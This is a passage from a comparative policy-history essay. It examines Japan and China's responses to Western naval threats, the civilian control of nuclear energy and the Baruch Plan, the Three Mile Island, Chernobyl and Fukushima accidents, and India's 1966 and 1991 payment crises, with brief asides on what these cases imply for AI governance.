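| "China" before the new threat | 180 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| "China" after it | 180 | 645.2 | 55.0 |

Before the steamships come, the divided "Japan" just breaks even, so it can afford the waste of having two governments. Once the threat at each end passes 1.6, the two governments run out of money, while a single government survives up to 6.8. In "China", a modest second threat makes central rule cost more than three times the available revenue, while two governments can easily cover their costs. A country much smaller than "Japan" cannot pay for its defence under either arrangement, which is how Koyama and colleagues explain why Korea, Vietnam and Sulu lost their independence.

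The model also covers the decision to reform. A government can carry out a land survey or break up local monopolies only if its capacity is above zero everywhere it rules. The single government in "Japan" already has capacity along the whole line, so it can reform without adding any. The two governments in "China" guard the ends, and with the numbers in the table neither has any capacity across about four-fifths of the line. They would have to extend it before reforming, so only officials who expect very large gains will support reform, and the rest will oppose it. This matches the disputes among Chinese officials and their change of mind in 1895, when they saw from Japan's victory how large the gains could be.

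Some of the historical record fits Koyama and colleagues' explanation well. In 1874 senior Chinese officials argued over whether to spend on the land frontier or the coast, and the court later put two regional viceroys in charge of coastal defence. In Japan the shogunate and its enemies both wanted unification but fought over who should lead it. Koyama and colleagues also draw a parallel with the ninth century, when Viking raids helped to unify England while raids from several sides helped to break up the much larger Carolingian empire. Because they chose this example themselves, it is a weaker test of their explanation than it looks.

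The result for "China" depends heavily on β, the rate at which power fades with distance. If β is 1 instead of 8, a single government costs about 48 after the naval threat arrives, less than two governments would. Railways and telegraphs reduce β, so the technology that exposed the Qing to attack could also have made their empire easier to hold together. The model explains the 1850s better than the decades when the court was rejecting railways. It also allows a central government only one base, which exaggerates the cost of central rule.

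### Rival explanations

Haym and Motin reject geography as an explanation. China had long land borders with expanding empires while Japan was surrounded by sea, so on a purely geopolitical view China should have been keener to reform. This is a good objection to the idea that more danger produces more reform, but it doesn't answer Koyama and colleagues, who argue that China struggled because of the number of fronts it faced.

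Haym and Motin argue that China's leaders and officials trusted the old methods because China had been Asia's leading power for centuries, while their Japanese counterparts had long felt weak. Many Chinese conservatives in the 1860s did believe that the country could beat the Europeans if it really wished to. But Haym and Motin identify deeply embedded practices partly by people's resistance to changing them, the same resistance they want to explain. Long dominance also cannot explain why, after 1901, the court accepted the need for reform but still could not carry it out. To explain that, they have to add that provincial elites no longer depended on Beijing.

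Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, treat ideas as the main cause of the two countries' different responses. They argue that new ideas took hold more easily in Japan because it lacked a strong central authority, while China's imperial ideology allowed defeats to be explained away until Japan defeated China in 1895. Serious discussion of reform in Beijing did follow that defeat, as their account implies. But the timing fits equally well with the account of Koyama and colleagues, who see the defeat as new information about the benefits of reform, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

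Another possibility is that Japan was better governed before Perry came. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's Little Divergence*, estimate that on the eve of the Opium War the Qing state collected at most 2% of national income in tax, while the shogunate collected more than 15% in its own lands. They assume that people produced only what they needed to eat, which inflates both percentages, so the contrast is more reliable than either figure. They also attribute the difference to distance. China's eighteen provinces covered twelve times the area of Japan, and an urgent document took up to ten days to get from Beijing to Shanghai. A ruler who cannot monitor his officials has to expect them to extort money from taxpayers, so he keeps official taxes low to avoid a rebellion.

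The Tokugawa also left behind a literate samurai class with long administrative experience, which made the new ministries and schools much easier to staff. This legacy doesn't explain why change came in 1868. Koyama (2020), reviewing Peer Vries's book *Averting a Great Divergence*, accepts that the Tokugawa economy gave Japan many of the preconditions for growth, but agrees with Vries that growth also took deliberate effort to build a central state. He asks which coalitions sustained that effort, and criticizes Vries for barely addressing the question.

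Yamada best explains why Japan reformed. He points out that other countries faced the same Western threat and failed to reform, so the threat alone cannot be the cause. Satsuma and Choshu had repaired their finances earlier in the century by promoting new crops and trade, and in doing so had given responsibility to capable samurai of low rank. These men had armies, experience of reform and no stake in the old hierarchy. China also had able provincial reformers, but the court could dismiss them. Yamada's account complements the model more than it contradicts it, because Koyama and colleagues say they cannot predict which side would win in Japan. If Yoshinobu's plan had succeeded, Japan might still have become more centralised, but with the great lords in charge.

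The Taiping war is a more serious problem for the model. The Qing handed military and tax powers to the provinces in the 1850s because they were losing to rebels at home. Two foreign fronts may explain why the court never fully took these powers back, but they poorly explain why it gave them up. Victory in 1864 also removed much of the urgency, and officials began to lose interest in deeper military reform.

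The court also feared its own provinces. It required Beijing's approval for any new administrative body and quietly encouraged attacks on powerful provincial officials. It kept land taxes low, partly because it expected local officials to pocket any increase and grow stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002) that rulers block new technology and institutions when they face little organised competition but fear that change will help somebody replace them, while secure rulers have no need to do so. The Qing were insecure after 1864, and the provincial assemblies of 1911 showed that their fears were reasonable.

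A comparison of only two countries cannot separate these causes cleanly. China was larger and more centralised than Japan, had been dominant for longer, and had just been through a far worse civil war, so almost any difference between them will seem to explain the outcome. Size and distance have the advantage of explaining several things at once, including the low taxes before 1850 and why unification was attractive in Japan. Explaining why unification happened in 1868, and why it went as far as it did, also requires looking at the role of the men from Satsuma and Choshu.

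### When to start the clock

Japan's institutions did not change quickly if the count starts with Perry's arrival in 1853. The shogunate lasted another fifteen years and the domains eighteen. In 1856, when the three-year test would apply, the shogun was still in office and the old order was intact. Starting the count later does not change the result, since even the bombardments of 1863–64 came about four years before the coup.

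Measured from January 1868, reform was rapid. Power changed hands at once, the lords gave up their domains on paper the next year, and the new government abolished the domains in 1871. Conscription and the land tax took about five years. The country's response to steamships was slower, because quick reform began only after fifteen years of foreign threat had weakened the one government that could have blocked a new order, and that government had fallen.

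China passes the three-year test more easily than Japan if the time is measured from the occupation of Beijing in 1900, because the court began to reorganise the army the following year. The two countries differ more in what lasted. Japan's prefectures, conscript army and land tax were all still in place ten years after the government introduced them. The Qing permanently abolished the examinations but had lost the throne by 1912, and within a few years rival warlords were fighting over the country.

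## Nuclear weapons and three reactor accidents

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. On 1 August 1946, President Harry Truman signed a law that transferred control of nuclear technology from the army to a civilian commission. An American plan for international control of the technology failed at the United Nations that year.

The next three shocks were reactor accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 changed American regulation but led to no treaty. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 led to two treaties within five months. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, governments agreed only on a nonbinding plan. Germany then closed all its reactors, while Japan shut its reactors down but later returned to nuclear power.

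### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington to try to explain why governments act on a problem at one moment and not another. He describes three streams that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the proposal stream, specialists spend years working out solutions, and those that look workable and affordable survive. The politics stream consists of public mood, elections and pressure from organised groups. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and someone with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

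Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that either does harm or shows that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials, so officials can't agree on an account beforehand. Birkland also thinks organised groups make a large difference. In his account, earthquakes advanced American policy more than hurricanes did because seismologists and engineers were pressing for action.

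Kingdon's scheme is easy to fit to any case afterwards, because an analyst can infer whether the politics were favourable from whether the law passed. A fair test needs evidence about each stream that dates from before the outcome.

### Civilian control of atomic energy

Soon after the war ended, in October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, a version of legislation that a wartime advisory committee had already drafted (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). The bill would have given control to a commission of military and civilian experts and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

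Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago and at Oak Ridge organised against the bill. Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon, who had persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and make him chairman, introduced a rival bill in December. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, opposed it because it gave the military too small a role and put the weapons in civilian custody. The Senate passed McMahon's bill in June 1946 and the House in July.

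The Atomic Energy Act fits Kingdon's account in most respects. The bomb had made the problem obvious, drafts existed, and a new lobby had formed. But the first proposal to be ready lost. It mainly forced a decision within months and gave the scientists something specific to attack.

The Act also changed less than it seems to. Both bills kept nuclear technology under state control, as the army had during the war, and the dispute was about who would run the monopoly. Governments had paid for the whole technology, so there were no private owners to resist state control. That makes the Act an awkward precedent for a government takeover of privately owned AI laboratories.

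Ten years later the Atomic Energy Commission was still in charge but had lost some of its powers. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the commission held almost the entire weapons stockpile under Truman, and that the military regained custody of nearly all of it from Eisenhower's presidency onward. The 1946 Act allowed this by letting the president order the commission to hand over weapons. The military still could not use them without the president's authority.

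### The Baruch Plan

The most detailed American plan for international control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, started from the view that inspection alone would not work. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. This would simplify inspection, because any country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, even if it used the plant peacefully. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the system collapsed.

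Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American position. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the report had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added it, and in his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for swift punishment of violators, with no great power allowed to veto it. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for Security Council debate.

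Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out supervision. The Security Council would oversee the process, and the veto would remain.

The veto took up much of the debate that followed. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks on to technical questions, where agreement looked easier, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, side with critics of the time who thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

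Inspection was a much deeper problem. Baruch wanted an early survey of every country's uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The plan asked it to reveal both while the United States went on making bombs. Inspections could also have identified targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that an inspection scheme thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their existence.

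The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that on 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. A scientific adviser had warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, so the offer may have been meant mainly to improve Moscow's image. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

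The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 30 December (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote in effect ended the plan, because it still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

American support was also weaker than the official policy implied. Many officials wanted to keep the bomb because the United States was rapidly shrinking its army in Europe, and most expected the American monopoly to last many years. Two senior government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

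Kingdon's scheme fits this case, and the test is fair because the political obstacle existed before the plan was presented. The problem was plain and the proposals were detailed, but Stalin had ordered his own bomb ten months before Baruch's speech. Truman could get the Atomic Energy Act with majorities in Congress, while the Baruch Plan needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which it would have kept permanently behind the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, might have. If so, the plan was not really a near miss, since such a large change was hardly possible even though governments seriously discussed it.

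The two American debates also interfered with each other. Scientists who might have worked on international control spent much of 1946 lobbying over the domestic bill, and conservatives who sided with the military on one question tended to do so on the other.

### After the Cuban Missile Crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals by the time they first agreed to limits. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war. The Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* lists two results besides the removal of the missiles: a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow, known as the "hotline", and a first step towards a ban on nuclear tests.

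The hotline and the test ban had both been proposed before the crisis. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces the hotline to talks that began in 1954 and to draft treaties from early 1962. Negotiations on a test ban had started in 1955 and had stalled over inspection. An underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake at a distance, so the Americans wanted on-site inspections, but the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy.

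The negotiators got round this by leaving out underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they agreed in twelve days in Moscow to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in August 1963. Underground testing continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association. The crisis had made both leaders more willing to agree, but the dispute of 1946 was as hard to settle as before, so they chose a treaty that avoided it.

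Broader agreements took longer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other, which gave both an interest in keeping the bomb from anyone else. Such interests can fade. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) notes that New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

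### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, followed by mistakes in the control room, melted part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the radioactive releases were too small to have any detectable effect on health. Even so, about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another in public, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident. The accident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, since an event can focus attention by revealing a danger even if it hurts almost nobody.

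The NRC quickly stationed its own inspectors at every plant, required operators to report serious events at once, and tightened training and emergency planning. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history of the accident, calls it the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* argued that a company could meet every government rule and still be unsafe, so the industry should also police itself. The companies agreed, and within nine months of the accident they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The institute inspects plants and compares their performance, so a badly run plant embarrasses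 its managers in front of their peers. Other companies have good reason to apply pressure, because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them.

The accident changed the rules more than it changed the regulator. Kemeny's commission also wanted to replace the five-member NRC with a single administrator, but Carter kept the NRC and gave its chairman more power. The accident also worsened a decline in the industry that had already begun. American utilities had ordered few reactors since the mid-1970s, when costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

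Other countries studied the accident, and the European Commission set up a group of experts, but nobody negotiated a treaty. No harmful radiation had crossed a border, and American regulators could correct the failings themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear matters, revised its voluntary safety standards and in 1982 began sending review teams to countries that invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it also published guidelines on helping other countries after an accident and on warning them about radioactive releases. The guidelines were not binding, but they soon proved useful.

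### Chernobyl and its two treaties

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected unusually high radiation. The Soviet government had told its neighbours nothing, and it admitted to an accident only after the Swedes asked. Fallout reached much of Europe. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and later resettled about 210,000 more.

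On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The first requires a government to notify the IAEA and any country at risk when an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border. The second sets out how governments ask for help and provide it. Negotiators had drafted both in about four weeks that summer.

The conventions are binding but require little. They set no safety standards for reactors and provided no compensation to farmers abroad who had to destroy crops. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it leaves each country to regulate its own plants.

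Three common explanations for the speed of the 1986 treaties are that the accident harmed other countries, that its cause was clear, and that an international agency already existed. Comparing it with the other two accidents helps to test these explanations separately.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm in other countries** | No | Yes | Little |
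| **Clear source** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Existing agency (IAEA)** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **International result** | Voluntary guidelines and reviews | Two binding conventions | Non-binding action plan |

Of the three conditions, only harm across borders distinguished Chernobyl from the other two accidents, so it is the best single explanation of why only Chernobyl led to treaties. The other two conditions were present in all three cases and so cannot explain the difference, but they may still have been necessary.

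The cause of the Chernobyl accident was only partly clear. Everybody knew where the radiation had come from, but experts disagreed about why the reactor had exploded. In 1986 the IAEA's safety advisers mostly blamed the operators, and in 1992 they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. The conventions were years old by then, so knowing the source had been enough for governments to agree on them. The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that a dispute over the source can delay agreement. The harm was worldwide and the World Health Organization already existed, yet governments quarrelled over where the virus had come from and took more than three years to negotiate a treaty. The quarrel was only one reason for the delay, because the treaty also covered costly matters such as sharing vaccines.

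The agency probably explains the speed better than the outcome. Both sides in the Cold War belonged to the IAEA and trusted its experts, and its guidelines from the previous two years gave negotiators a starting point. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude from other crises that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and expertise, and they therefore argue for drafting AI treaties in advance. But an established agency is not always necessary, since governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning landmines in fourteen months outside the usual UN forums.

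A fourth explanation is that the Soviet Union wanted a treaty. In May 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed on television an international system for early warning of nuclear accidents, although his own government had just failed to give such a warning. He was promising more openness at home and wanted arms agreements abroad, and the secrecy after the explosion had damaged him in both. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union was the country whose consent mattered most, and it was secretly building a bomb.

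Birkland's definition fits Chernobyl less well than it fits Three Mile Island, because Soviet officials knew about the accident two days before the rest of the world. But their silence helped to produce the treaty, because governments could then see exactly which rule was missing, and it was easy to adopt.

### Fukushima and the non-binding plan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Television showed the explosions almost as they happened. The accident was a very clear focusing event by Birkland's definition, yet the international response was weaker than in 1986. That September the IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that encouraged governments to reassess their plants and invite foreign reviewers, but did not require them to do so.

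One reason is that the treaties after Chernobyl had already supplied the simplest missing rules, and another is cost. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 safety convention to require countries to design new reactors, and upgrade old ones, to limit radioactive releases. Several countries, including the United States and Russia, opposed the amendment. In February 2015 governments adopted a nonbinding declaration with similar aims.

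The Swiss proposal is useful evidence on Kingdon's streams because only political agreement was missing. The problem was familiar, a text was ready and an agency was available to manage the talks. The proposal would have required governments to rebuild power stations, a much larger commitment than their 1986 promise to notify one another of an accident.

### Germany and Japan

Germany had 17 power reactors when the accident happened, and they supplied a little over a fifth of its electricity. Japan had 54, which supplied nearly 30%.

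| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **First response** | Took eight reactors out of service in March 2011 | Reactors stopped one by one, and none was running by May 2012 |
| **Main legal change** | A law in 2011 to close every reactor by the end of 2022 | A new regulator in 2012 and stricter safety rules in 2013 |
| **Return to nuclear power** | None; the last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023 | First restart under the new rules in August 2015 |
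| **Position in early 2026** | No power reactors | 15 reactors restarted, out of 33 still usable |

Germany's decision looks very fast. Within days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop for three months, while an eighth, already out of service, stayed shut. At the end of June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close all 17 in stages. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years only the previous autumn.

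That extension had overturned an older law. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had banned new reactors and given each existing one a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it closed. The last would probably have closed in the early 2020s. The legal change of 2011 was rapid and was still in force ten years later, but in one sense it was also a restoration, because Merkel returned to roughly the timetable that her government had abandoned a few months earlier.

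The older law made the decision much easier. Officials had a tested timetable, energy companies had planned around it for most of a decade, and the two parties that had written it were certain to support closure. If Merkel had needed to invent a plan, she might have ordered only new safety checks, as many other governments did.

The law owed much to the anti-nuclear movement. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-western Germany, and the project never went ahead. The Greens, who grew partly out of such protests, entered the Bundestag in 1983, and after Chernobyl the Social Democrats also turned against nuclear power. Tens of thousands of people marched in Berlin against Merkel's extension in September 2010, six months before Fukushima. Two weeks after the accident, Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and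 the state got Germany's first Green premier. As Birkland would expect, the accident strengthened people who were already organised. The German case also supports the gradual view of institutional change, because the three months in 2011 completed a shift that had taken more than thirty years.

An earlier phase-out decision is not enough to ensure that reactors close, though. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum, and its parliament resolved to close all reactors by 2010. It then dropped the deadline, and six reactors are still running. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, a year after Germany's, and repealed it in 2025. In Germany, the Greens remained strong enough to make reversal politically risky, and after 2011 Merkel's own party was also committed to closure.

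Japan had no comparable law and did not pass one after the accident. Its reactors must stop for inspection roughly every thirteen months, and in 2011 and 2012 most did not restart, because local leaders would not agree or the government wanted more checks. Two ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and for nearly two years after that Japan used no nuclear power. But the companies still owned the reactors and could apply to restart them, so a government that wanted nuclear power back did not have to repeal a law.

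Many Japanese people wanted to end nuclear power. A rally in Tokyo in July 2012 drew 75,000 people by the police's count and 170,000 by the organisers'. That September the government set out a plan to phase out reactors in the 2030s, though the cabinet did not fully adopt it. The Liberal Democratic Party, which had built up the industry during its decades in power, won the election in December and dropped the plan. Japan had no established Green party that could take votes from it over this, and voters had other worries, above all the economy.

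Geography is another possible explanation. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and has no power lines to other countries, while Germany had its own coal and could trade electricity with its neighbours. The cost of imported gas strengthened the case for restarting Japan's reactors. But Japan managed without them for nearly two years, so it was not physically forced to return to nuclear power. Closure was more expensive in Japan because of its energy supplies, and fewer politicians there were willing to accept the expense because of differences in parties and laws.

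The old order has not fully returned in Japan. The old regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its replacement, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is independent enough that in 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible fault beneath it. Courts and prefectural governors have also delayed restarts for years. But government policy has mostly returned to supporting nuclear power. A 2023 law lets reactors run for more than sixty years by not counting time they spent shut down. The energy plan of February 2025 dropped an earlier promise to rely on nuclear power as little as possible and aims for it to supply about 20% of electricity in fiscal 2040. In January 2026 the company that owns Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the disaster.

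Germany came under pressure to reverse its nuclear phase-out in 2022, when Russia cut off most of the country's gas. The government kept the last three reactors running for three and a half months beyond the deadline and then closed them. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since called the phase-out a mistake, but the companies are dismantling the plants, and a new government could not bring them back by changing the law.

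## India's payments crises of 1966 and 1991

India ran short of foreign currency in 1966 and again in 1991. Both times the government loosened its controls on trade and devalued the rupee, which made imports more expensive and Indian exports cheaper abroad. It restored most of the controls within a few years of the 1966 crisis, but the 1991 reforms went much further and lasted.

These were financial crises, which differ from most technological shocks in two ways. A government running out of foreign currency can work out how many weeks it has left, and it can turn to lenders who want particular policies in return. But the two crises are easier to compare than Japan and China in the 1850s, because both hit the same country and Congress party governments carried out both sets of reforms.

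The controls served a strategy called import substitution, in which a country builds up its own industry by keeping foreign goods out. India set high tariffs, rationed imports by licence, and required most large firms to get a licence to open or expand a factory. Mukherji (2005), in *Economic Transition in a Plural Polity*, notes that these controls created groups with a stake in the system, including protected industrialists, the officials and politicians who controlled permits, and workers with secure jobs.

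### The devaluation of 1966

In the spring of 1966 India held roughly $600 million in reserves, enough for about two and a half months of imports. The United States had suspended aid the previous September, during India's war with Pakistan. The monsoon had also failed, and India depended on American grain. The World Bank wanted India to devalue and relax its import controls. The planning minister, Asoka Mehta, promised the Bank's president that India would do both and also simplify industrial licensing, according to *The Aborted Promise of Economic Liberalisation in Mid-1960s* (Kashyap 2020).

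On 6 June 1966 the government raised the price of a dollar from 4.76 to 7.50 rupees, which cut the rupee's value by 36.5%. It also let 59 priority industries import materials more freely and abolished export subsidies. Losing the subsidies cancelled part of the benefit to exporters, so the effective devaluation was smaller than the official one.

Indira Gandhi, prime minister since January, had decided to devalue the rupee with a handful of officials and three ministers. The 1991 Project (2024), an archive on India's reforms, recounts that this group kept its plans quiet at home even though the government had already committed to them abroad. The ruling Congress party's executive committee then condemned the devaluation. In the archive's view, politicians argued only about whether to devalue, although experts had useful advice on how to do it.

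The monsoon failed again that summer. Wholesale prices rose by 13.9% in 1966–67 and 11.6% the year after, according to Business Standard. Foreign donors pledged about $900 million for the first year but did not keep up the support that India had expected. Business Standard calls the aid disappointing, while Kashyap overstates the shortfall by writing that the aid did not materialise. President Lyndon Johnson released American grain a little at a time.

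Gandhi denied that donors had pressed her to devalue. In July she visited Moscow and signed a statement criticising the American bombing of Vietnam. Congress won only 283 of 520 seats in the general election of February 1967, and over the next two years it lost power in eight states.

The government brought back export subsidies within months of the devaluation and later tightened import controls again. In 1969 it nationalised 14 large banks and passed a law restricting the growth of big companies. The rupee stayed at its new value, but the episode counts as a restoration because officials again decided who could import and what firms could make.

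### The reforms of July 1991

India borrowed heavily in the 1980s. The combined deficit of the central and state governments reached about 10% of national income in the second half of the decade. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 then raised the price of oil. Mukherji calculates that this cost India about 1% of national income, no more than the oil shocks of the 1970s. India had survived those shocks without a crisis on this scale, but by 1990 it was more heavily in debt. Moody's cut India's credit rating in October, foreign lenders stopped lending, and Indians living abroad withdrew about $1.3 billion from their accounts in nine months. In April 1991 the government sold 20 tonnes of gold to a Swiss bank, and in July it shipped another 47 tonnes to the Bank of England.

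A new Congress government under P. V. Narasimha Rao took office on 21 June 1991, when India had too little foreign currency to pay for two weeks of imports. Rao appointed Manmohan Singh, an economist and former central bank governor, as finance minister. They devalued the rupee in two steps, on 1 and 3 July. C. Rangarajan, then deputy governor of the central bank, later recalled that he had already announced the second step when Singh phoned to stop it because Rao was having doubts.

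On 4 July the government abolished a large part of import licensing and tied many other imports to export earnings, according to the minister's later statement to the Parliament of India (1991). On 24 July it presented a new industrial policy and a budget that cut the highest tariff rate to 150%. Firms now needed a licence in only 18 industries, and the number of industries reserved for the state fell from 17 to 8, according to teaching notes from an Indian university, CSJMU (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *India Unveils Sweeping New Industrial Policy* (1991) reported that foreigners could own up to 51% of companies in many industries that India had long protected. Even so, the Government of India's *Statement on Industrial Policy* (1991) opens by praising Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister who had built the old system.

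| | 1966 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reserves** | About $600 million, or two and a half months of imports | About $1 billion, or less than two weeks of imports |
| **Devaluation** | 36.5% on 6 June | About 18% on 1 and 3 July |
| **Tariffs** | Some import duties cut | Highest rate cut to 150%, with further cuts later |
| **Industrial licensing** | Relaxed slightly, then tightened | Abolished in all but 18 industries |
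| **Ten years later** | Tighter controls than before | Reforms in force and extended |

India cut tariffs much more slowly than it removed licensing. The trade-weighted average tariff fell from 72.5% in 1991 to 29% in 2002–03, and India kept limits on the quantity of some imports until April 2001. Other parties governed after 1996 and continued the reforms. By 1999 only six industries still needed a licence.

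### Why only the second set of reforms lasted

Drought and withheld aid explain much of why the 1966 liberalization did not last. Food prices would have risen that year even without the devaluation of the rupee, but the public saw inflation follow it. In 1991 the harvest was adequate, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, provided the money it had promised. If rain and aid had arrived in 1966, some of the looser import rules might have survived. It seems less likely that the government would have gone on to abolish industrial licensing, because few people in it wanted to.

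The severity of the shortage does not explain the difference either. Reserves had already fallen below two weeks' worth of imports in January 1991, when Chandra Shekhar was prime minister. His government borrowed from the IMF but made no comparable reforms, and it collapsed in March without passing a full budget.

Congress had a large majority in parliament in 1966, but Rao began the 1991 reforms without one and had to rely on a divided opposition that did not want another election. Rajiv Gandhi, prime minister from 1984 to 1989, had held about three-quarters of the seats and still could not push through most of the trade reforms he wanted. India therefore fits poorly with the finding in *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) that governments are more likely to stabilise their finances when a crisis coincides with strong government.

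A better explanation is that by 1991 senior officials had their own plan. In the 1980s the government had set up committees to examine what was wrong with trade policy, financial controls and state-owned companies. Indira Gandhi had also changed her mind, and in a 1981 speech she complained that her leftist friends "continue to think in archaic terms". In June 1990 Montek Ahluwalia, an official who had worked at the World Bank, circulated a paper that proposed lower tariffs, freer foreign investment and more flexible labour laws. Singh had argued for exports in his doctoral thesis in the early 1960s. The new government could announce a programme within five weeks because officials had spent a decade working on it.

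Ownership of a plan is a matter of degree. Some of Indira Gandhi's advisers in 1966 believed in devaluation, and in 1991 the IMF had great influence over a country that could not pay its bills. But the reformers of 1991 were willing to defend their policies in public. When members of parliament accused Singh of showing his 1992 budget to the World Bank first, he replied that a country seeking help had to talk to its creditors, because "it is not a world where there is charity". He added that the letter of policy behind India's request for assistance was already before parliament.

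Mukherji wrote in 2005 that the three main business federations supported the trade and investment reforms from 1991 to 1993. In *State, Ideas and Economic Reform in India* (2014), he wrote that powerful companies opposed substantial deregulation in 1991. These accounts can both be true if firms accepted reforms they didn't want. Protected manufacturers still liked protection, but they needed imported parts, and only the IMF would lend India the currency to buy them. Once the currency shortage eased, some changed their position, and in 1993 a group of leading industrialists known as the Bombay Club began to demand better terms for Indian firms against foreign competitors. By then the government had had two years to make the reforms hard to undo.

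Business had less reason to support reform in 1966 than in 1991. Devaluation made imported machinery more expensive, and firms that already held import licences had been profiting from the scarcity of imports.

The Soviet Union's decline contributed to India's change of policy in July 1991, although the country did not dissolve until December. In 1966 Indira Gandhi could turn to Moscow when relations with Washington soured, and Soviet planning was still a respected model. By 1991 the Soviet economy was failing and its trade with India was shrinking. Mukherji thinks China had a greater influence on Indian opinion. Indian officials could dismiss South Korea and Taiwan as too small to be relevant, but China was larger than India and had grown quickly by opening to trade.

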